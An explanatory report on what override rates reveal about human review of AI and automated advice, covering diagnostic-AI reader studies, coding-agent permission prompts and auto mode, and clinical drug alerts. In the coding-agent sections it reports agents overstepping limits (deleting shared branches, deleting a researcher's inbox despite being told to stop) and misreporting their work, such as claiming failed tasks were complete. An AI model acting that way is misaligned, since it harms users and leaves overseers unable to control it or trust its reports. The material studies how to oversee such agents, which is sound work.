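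Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them by design. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's correct advice after a wrong first answer 29.6% of the time (RAIR), and kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong 71.9% of the time (RSR). They mostly stuck to their own answers whether or not they were right. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, RAIR rose to 38.9%, which was only just statistically significant, and RSR hardly changed.

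A single score can hide whether people are following correct advice more often or overriding wrong advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement came from following correct advice more often, so a company that wanted its reviewers to catch mistakes could not rely on the overall score.

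Recording a first judgement roughly doubles the reviewer's work on each case, and the right answer still has to come from another source. It may also change the behaviour being measured. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) notes that forcing people to think about AI advice can reduce over-reliance, so reviewers who have to commit to an amount first may be more careful than usual. A desk could limit the extra work and the change in behaviour by asking for a first judgement in only a small random share of cases.

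### Clinicians reading images of the ear

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. In the study, 3 professors, 5 senior residents and 5 junior residents diagnosed 100 images of the ear, then diagnosed the same images three months later with the AI's answers in view. For the main diagnosis, they chose between chronic middle-ear infection, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI was right on 95 of the images.

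The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 31.7% of those diagnoses were correct.

Yi and colleagues don't report RAIR or RSR, but their published counts allow a close estimate of both. Clinicians who were initially wrong switched to a correct AI answer about 85% of the time. Those who were initially right kept their answer against a wrong AI roughly 68% to 72% of the time. The second estimate is a range because the counts don't fully separate cases in which the clinician and the AI began with different wrong diagnoses. It is also based on only 41 to 46 readings out of 1,300. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, criticise both measures because using only a subset of cases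 makes the results less certain.

The same counts imply that 64 to 69 of the 104 rejections were mistakes, because the AI was right. In a few of the others, the AI was wrong but the clinician replaced its diagnosis with another wrong one. All three groups did much better with the AI than without it. Junior residents, for example, went from 54.4% to 86.6% correct. But no group matched the 95% that the AI achieved alone, so the clinicians would have done better on these images by accepting every answer.

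The professors and the junior residents are also a real example of similar rates with different meanings. After an initial disagreement, professors rejected the AI in 26 of their 300 readings (8.7%), and junior residents did so in 48 of 500 (9.6%). The professors' final diagnosis was correct in 42% of their rejections, compared with 17% for the junior residents. A hospital that counted only rejections would have missed this difference. Still, 26 rejections by three people are too few to conclude much about professors in general.

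In this reader study, the clinicians looked at still images, without a patient to examine or treat, and typically spent 3 seconds on each. The researchers had removed completely normal ears and images on which two specialists disagreed. Removing difficult images and using a single hospital could both make the AI look better than it would elsewhere. Because everyone read the images without AI first, some of the improvement may reflect learning or memory. Some changes certainly did not come from following the AI. In 33 readings, a clinician whose first answer matched the AI's correct one gave a wrong answer three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation in how one person reads the same image.

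*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which seven radiologists examined X-rays of children with brittle bones. The radiologists alone were right on 83.4% of examinations and the AI alone on 74.8%, so accepting every AI answer would have made them less accurate. Radiologists with the AI reached 90.7%. They mainly used it to discard fractures that they had wrongly reported. The less accurate AI was still useful because its mistakes differed from theirs and they didn't always follow it.

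### Agreement is not correctness

The agent at Desk B was right on 80% of credits, but its accuracy would appear to be 95% if the company treated the human decisions as the right answers. This method counts each override as an AI error and each approval as a success. It is tempting because the company already has the human decisions.

Doctors have the same difficulty when they compare AI advice with the decisions of tumour boards, the groups of specialists who plan cancer treatment. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed 29 studies and found that AI systems typically agreed with the boards in 62% to 76% of cases. They caution that the boards are an imperfect standard because different boards can decide differently about similar patients. Agreement also depends on how finely researchers divide the options. In one study of 179 people with colon cancer, the AI and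 the board agreed in 70.4% of cases when there were three options, and in 91.1% when there were only two, to give further treatment after surgery or not.

Some boards overruled the AI because of a patient's other illnesses, earlier side effects or wishes, which nobody had included in the AI's input. Liu and colleagues do not assume that such disagreements are AI errors. The advice was wrong for the patient but may have been reasonable given the information supplied. It makes sense for an auditor to count it as wrong when measuring harm. The auditor should also record separately that the input was incomplete, because this affects what needs fixing. A better model would make the same mistake with the same input.

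Agreement can also be high because people already held the same view before they saw the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues analysed four medical studies with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but how much the AI improved decisions varied considerably between the studies.

### When the override rate changes

Managers often watch the trend even if they distrust the level. Suppose Desk A's override rate rises from 5% to 8%. This could happen in at least three ways:

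- **The AI gets worse.** A new version raises the agent's error rate from 5% to 8.8%, and the reviewers are as good as before. After review, 2.7% of credits are wrong.
- **The staff become more suspicious.** After a widely discussed mistake, reviewers override 4.2% of correct credits instead of 1.1%. They catch no more errors than before, and 5% of credits are wrong after review, the same as with no reviewers at all.
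- **The cases change.** Reviewers have always overridden 2% of simple claims and 14% of claims for damaged goods. After the holidays, damaged goods go from a quarter of all claims to half. Neither the agent nor the reviewers have changed how they handle either type.

A steady override rate can be equally misleading. If the agent's error rate doubled to 10% while the catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, Desk A's override rate would stay at 5%, but its final error rate would rise from 2% to 7%. This is plausible if reviewers who rarely see a mistake gradually pay less attention.

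Separate tests can help distinguish these causes. Running the new version of the agent on a fixed set of old cases with known answers shows whether the AI has changed, and seeding errors again shows whether the reviewers have changed. Comparing override rates within each type of claim shows how much of the rise comes from the mix of cases. The audit also needs repeating. Wang estimates how long a check remains valid by dividing the error a company can tolerate by the speed at which performance drifts. If Desk A can tolerate a change of 2 percentage points and its agent drifts by half a point a month, last winter's audit would be out of date after four months.

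## Do few overrides mean a good system or an inattentive reviewer?

Some of the largest public records on this question come from coding agents. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a computer. In manual mode, it shows a prompt before most of these actions, asking the user to allow or reject them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts.

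An override rate depends on both the AI's errors and the reviewers' attention, so the 3% that users reject could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything objectionable or that users rarely look. Many users may click "approve" by reflex, as Anthropic suspects, but the approval rate is weak evidence of it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage an agent can do. The other 720 would each have prompted a person for approval. An automated reviewer examined all 720 instead and approved 713, or 99%, so an attentive person could easily approve 97%.

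### Prompts and plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they are willing to say no to the agent.

One explanation is that a plan is easier to judge, because it describes the intended work as a whole and the user can compare that with what they wanted. Permission prompts arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, and each shows a single command that may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

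Developers' accounts also suggest that they intervene mainly to correct the direction of the work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can spot a misunderstanding more easily in a plan than in one command out of two hundred.

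However, the 39% does not measure the share of errors that users catch, because plans may be wrong more often than commands, and a user may reject a good plan to add a requirement they had forgotten. Users can also miss dangers when they approve plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent prepared to delete the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A plan that repeated the user's words would have looked fine because it would not have said which copies the agent would delete.

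An action can also look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so the permission prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

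Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
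| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising it around the consequence could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each screen. Still, the results suggest that the content of a prompt matters as well as the reviewer's diligence. But reviewers took twice as long with the last screen as with the first and refused a few more safe requests.

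### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured a catch rate directly by seeding an error. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

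The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the commands past auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
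|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The testers were therefore less likely to catch a command when auto mode had missed it, which is when a second check would have been most useful.

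The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. This looks like approval fatigue, the equivalent of alert fatigue in hospitals. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

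Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they did so about as often as Claude Code users reject prompts in general (3%), then early in a session they would have been five or six times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a harmless one. After 50 prompts, when they rejected 5% of dangerous commands, they would barely have distinguished the two.

In the earlier tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. The company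 says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Testers and working developers

The testers had no project of their own to protect. A developer who sees a command that would erase their company's customer database has much more reason to stop, and is more likely to recognise the database's name. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. They also worked for one session, while a developer may answer prompts from the same agent for months.

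In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of working developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't measure how many bad actions were approved.

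Some experiments have found much higher catch rates than 13.6%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked those 7 actions 59.6% of the time. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues blocked 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative screen.

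In both experiments, bad actions were common and the sessions lasted roughly 10 to 20 minutes. Anthropic's testers had one bad command to find among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work. But the studies also differ in their tasks and participants, so the rarity of bad commands may not explain the whole gap. Deciding which actions to allow in Yan's study was also partly a matter of taste. Most participants let the agent phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but only about a third let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

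It seems likely that many working developers would miss a rare dangerous command. The 13.6% itself shouldn't be treated as their catch rate.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

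This comparison uses real outcomes, which the experiment lacked, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Manual approval would then have about 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 and auto mode about 0.72, reversing the ranking. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

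A harmful action in a manual session may also have run without anyone being asked to approve it. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, such as any Python program. Manual mode follows these broad rules, while auto mode ignores them. Some of the damage could therefore come from users' rules rather than from careless approvals.

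The grading model could have made mistakes too, and Anthropic sells the product that the results favour. An outside group could resolve much of this uncertainty by randomly assigning developers to one mode or the other and having people who don't know which mode was used judge the harm.

### Interruptions and questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps than new users but interrupt more turns (about 9% against 5%). A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message until it next stops. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% for new users to over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a change from approving actions to monitoring them.

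That is plausible, although some of the extra interruptions may replace rejected prompts. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The Decoder played down the rise, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The rise in success makes inattention a less likely explanation for the fall. But the evidence is limited because the two figures don't cover the same sessions, as the success rate is only for the hardest tasks, and because Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

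Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the agent's own stops in 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To add technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
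| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

In about a third of interruptions, people gave corrections or missing context, and some of these may have included facts that the agent couldn't have known. At least 19% of interruptions had nothing to do with a fault in the agent's work. An interruption rate is therefore a poor substitute for an override rate unless someone records the reasons. Reasons also matter when the agent itself stops, because a question about a vague instruction might show that it recognised its uncertainty, but a request for a password doesn't.

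According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but independent data show the reverse. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two studies may count questions differently, and the SWE-chat data are more recent, running to September 2026. Developers who publish their sessions may also work differently from the average customer.

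Both measures miss most of the disagreement in SWE-chat. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, typically by correcting the agent or reporting a failure once it had finished. Only 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in a saved version of the project. Agents rewrote some of the rest, but developers discarded most of it. A developer could approve every command in a session and then throw away the result, and the permission log would contain only approvals.

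Even conversation logs are incomplete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Only 9% had a visible resolution. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91% and corrected itself without prompting in 3%. The count leaves out cases where a developer quietly repaired the code by hand, because the conversation contained no objection.

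### Approving every action or stepping in when needed

Anthropic concludes from its February study that people needn't approve every action as long as they are "in a position to intervene when it matters", and it advises against rules that would require such approval. The seeded-command experiment supports the criticism of constant prompts, since the prompts stopped only one dangerous command in seven.

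The main argument for approval is that it holds an action until someone decides, whereas an interruption can come too late. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

There is also no published catch rate for people who monitor agents. Monitoring is hard to sustain when the longest turns last over 45 minutes, as they did in January 2026. It also depends on accurate information, and in 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a failed task was complete. Intervening also requires precise tools, but in interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 12 experienced users found the existing tools for correcting an agent too coarse.

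Which approach is better depends largely on whether the action can be undone. A bad edit to a file with a saved history can be reversed in a few minutes, so checking the finished work is usually enough. Deleting a live database may be permanent, so it is better to require approval first. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models appeared irreversible, according to Claude's own classification. If people had to approve only those, they would see about 8 requests per 1,000 actions.

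In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Some interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave blanket approval for most actions but kept certain commands and passwords off-limits. For them, a low override rate partly reflects a decision about which actions to review.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers, though. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved everything one by one. Participants had personally approved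 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A short session may not cause much fatigue for fewer prompts to relieve, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will use the time they save to read more closely.

Software updates can also change what the logs measure. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. It returns to manual approval only after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If a company's developers rejected 300 commands last spring and 20 this autumn, the agent may have improved, the developers may have become less attentive, or an update may have changed the default mode. To find out, the company would need to record each session's permission mode and count automated blocks separately from human rejections. In the survey by Wu and colleagues,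 only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions at all.

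## Why do clinicians override most automated alerts?

Hospitals were recording overrides long before coding agents existed. Most alerts that clinicians dismiss come from fixed rules rather than models trained on data. Someone writes a condition, such as "the patient takes the heart drug digoxin and has low potassium", and the alert appears whenever a patient's record meets it.

The error rates of such rules are weak evidence about the error rates of a modern AI system. Rules are also easier to fix, because an analyst can read the condition and add an exception. But with either kind of system, an alert interrupts the clinician's work, and they have a few seconds to decide whether it applies to the patient. The log is also hard to interpret in both cases. Xie and colleagues point out that AI-based alerts add complications, because clinicians' responses also depend on the model's uncertainty,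 their trust in the model and who is accountable.

### Override rates since 2000

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of 17 papers, provides the most frequently cited range, with clinicians overriding 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. These included warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Clinicians overrode only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings.

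Several recent override rates are near or above the top of that range. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* gives a rate of 98% for 850,672 medication alerts in the same year. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a rate of 95% in two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, more than most doctors could read with much care.

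Override rates also depend on how hard the software makes it to continue past an alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54%, and mandatory alerts stopped 97%. A hospital could therefore lower its override rate by making more alerts mandatory, without changing the advice.

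Doctors also accept some alerts only temporarily. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts an alert as overridden if the doctor cancels the order but places an identical one within 48 hours, because many doctors did this. A log of only first responses would record these alerts as accepted.

### Differences between specialties

Override rates can vary widely even for a single kind of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) covers alerts at Sanford Health, a US health system, from May 2020 to December 2024. The alerts appeared when someone prescribed ibuprofen or a similar painkiller to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs, which may raise the risk of side effects. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%.

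| Specialty | Alerts | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 75 | 3 | 4% |
| Inpatient care | 462 | 66 | 14% |
| Orthopaedics | 371 | 116 | 31% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 523 | 52% |
| Rheumatology | 112 | 64 | 57% |

Patients' histories probably explain much of the difference in override rates between emergency doctors and rheumatologists. Prescribers overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had been prescribed one of these painkillers before, but only 4% for those who had not. Rheumatologists treat long-term joint disease, so many of their patients have probably taken such drugs for years. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found a similar pattern for drug interactions. Clinicians' odds of accepting an alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug.

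Even after Massmann and colleagues adjusted for history and two other factors, the odds of an override were still 2.7 times as high in primary care as elsewhere. Primary care doctors may have less time or different patients, or may be less familiar with genetic results.

Patients who have felt fine on these painkillers for a year may still be at risk, because high doses taken for a long time can cause serious bleeding. Their history therefore doesn't prove that the overrides were right. Accepting an alert isn't always an improvement either, because the study counted a switch to another type of painkiller, such as an opioid, as acceptance. Massmann and colleagues think many of these patients would have received an opioid anyway.

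### Experts who judged the overrides

Researchers usually ask experts to review overrides to find out whether they were justified. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this for drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already removed many unimportant warnings, and clinicians still overrode 60% of the rest. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, or 496 in total.

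A panel of doctors and pharmacists considered 338 of these overrides (68%) appropriate. A pharmacist then read the patients' charts and found that the clinicians had done what they said they would do, such as ordering a blood test, in 214 cases. If an appropriate override requires both a sound decision and the promised follow-up, the share falls to 43%.

The sample covers only the heaviest overriders, so it probably makes clinicians look worse than average. The panel also classed whole groups of drug combinations as inappropriate, largely on the basis of reference works, so it could have judged a doctor's decision inappropriate even when the doctor had a good reason for using one in a particular patient.

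Other reviews have reached very different results. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compares 23 studies in which experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%. In one of these studies, only 12% of interaction overrides were judged appropriate. That study involved some of the same researchers as Slight's and also covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011.

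Yet the judges within each study mostly agreed. Poly and colleagues report kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judges therefore applied their criteria consistently, but another team may have chosen different criteria. Some of the spread also comes from differences in the alerts and patients, so a hospital can't apply another hospital's figure to its own overrides.

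An appropriate override also doesn't always mean that the alert was wrong. In a 2003 study covered by van der Sijs, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. The interaction was real, but the doctor may have judged the treatment worth the risk or planned to watch for side effects. Van der Sijs therefore separates correct alerts from useful ones. Override precision counts only the overrides in which the software's output was wrong, so it differs from the rate at which experts approve of overrides.

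Few studies follow patients after an override. Van der Sijs found three that did, in which harm from a drug followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Many of these events were not preventable, because a drug can cause harm even when prescribing it was the right decision. Studies in intensive care by Wong and colleagues, included in the review by Poly and colleagues, found more harm after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. This difference is better evidence of a safety problem than a high override rate alone.

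### Irrelevant alerts, known exceptions and duplicates

The allergy alerts in Alabama show how an override rate of almost 99% can arise. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record. The rest were for related drugs, so a codeine prescription could trigger an alert for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

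Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts, assuming that patients who had received the drug tolerated it. That would need care, because a record that a nurse gave a drug does not show how the patient felt afterwards.

It is also unclear whether prescribers overrode the alerts because patients had taken the drug before. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients with a record of receiving the drug and 98.8% for patients without one. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. At Sanford Health, by contrast, the patient's history made a large difference.

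The remaining allergy alerts may also have been irrelevant, or prescribers may have dismissed nearly all of them by habit, or both. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often knew when a false alarm was coming and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it.

Repeated alerts add to the number of overrides. If a doctor has good reason to override an alert and the software shows it six times, the log will contain six overrides for one decision. The Alabama hospital's software produced an average of 11 allergy alerts per patient in a year, and some of these repeated a warning that a prescriber had already considered.

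### An alert at the wrong moment

An alert can also give good advice too early. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart and required a response. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. One wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA [alert] THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT", and another wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

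The most common reason for overriding the alert was that the doctor planned to measure the patient's blood pressure again, which is sensible before changing someone's drugs. The alert still seems to have worked. In a trial that randomly assigned doctors to see the alerts or not, doctors placed orders in line with the recommendations in 49.9% of cases with the alerts and 34.6% without them, and blood pressure improved more in the alert group. Some doctors apparently dismissed the message, talked to the patient, and then ordered the treatment in the usual way. A manager who looked only at the override rate might have removed a useful alert.

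In four cases, a doctor seems to have accidentally ordered a drug by accepting the alert, and the patient pointed out the mistake. One patient had noticed a drug on their visit summary that they had never taken.

### Reason codes and angry comments

The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are sometimes missing or unreliable. In the Saudi hospitals, clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. In the study by Slight and colleagues, the most common code was "will monitor as recommended", but of the 121 appropriate overrides with this code, the chart showed that the clinician had done the monitoring in only 43. The code recorded what clinicians intended to do, and they may sometimes have just picked the first option on the list.

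A missing explanation can be equally misleading. Clinicians chose "other" without adding any text in 80 of the 496 overrides, and the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them. Some clinicians also write reasons as if a colleague would read them. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that some reasons passed responsibility to another person, who often couldn't see them. If a clinician writes "pharmacy to check dose" and the pharmacist never receives the message, the dose may go unchecked.

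The comments clinicians type when they override an alert have proved good at exposing faulty alerts. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing overrides noticed that some comments sounded furious. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues investigated whether the anger was justified. They examined the 120 alert rules that had at least ten comments, reading up to 50 comments for each and comparing them with the patients' records and the rule's logic.

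Of the 282 rules that showed an alert during the study, 62 were broken, meaning that at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's own logic. Another 13 followed their logic but didn't account for something important in the patient's chart. Together, these made up more than a quarter of the rules.

One of the broken rules, for digoxin, was supposed to trigger an alert if the patient's potassium was below 3.0 or had not been measured for 90 days. But it also did so when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood sample was damaged) instead of a number. One doctor commented, "no potassium on file, but there was a K done!" After analysts corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule asked for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine, including those who only used it as eye drops. After analysts fixed it, the number of alerts hardly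 changed, probably because few of them had been for eye-drop patients.

Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to find faulty rules without reading everything:

| How they ranked the rules | Faulty or improvable rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | About 12 |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 |
| A simple text classifier trained on labelled comments | 17 |

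The tone of the comments helped identify faulty rules, but the number of comments did not. The classifier found only one more faulty rule than the list of irritated words and took much more work to set up, so Partners didn't keep it. Instead, the team that maintains the alerts now gets a daily email of every comment, with the angry ones highlighted.

Comments can't reveal an alert that fails to appear. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) identified updates to medical codes, software upgrades and transfers between computer systems as recurring causes of faults. Partners therefore also monitors how often each alert appears and checks for changes to the codes behind it.

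### Screening 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) started by counting overrides at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. They looked for alerts that interrupted staff between January and June 2023 and led to no action, excluding warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. Of about 1,500 different alerts that could interrupt staff, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

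They then plotted how often each of the 11 alerts appeared over time. Eight appeared at a stable rate, and three had become much more frequent. They also sorted the overrides by hospital, department and type of user, which showed where a problem was concentrated. Staff overrode the 11 alerts about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the others.

A panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff discussed why people overrode the eight stable alerts. These are four of them:

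| Alert | Override rate | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified | 99% | Appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it |
| Suicidal thoughts | 98% | Depends on past diagnoses such as depression, not on the reason for admission |
| Allergies not verified | 98% | Can repeat a check that a nurse or pharmacist has yet to complete |
| Blood transfusion record incomplete | 96% | Asks for documents that staff can't complete at that point |

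The panel judged that four of the eight alerts, including the transfusion alert, exist mainly because of regulation. The hospital can't switch off such an alert just because staff ignore it, but it may be able to show it at a better time.

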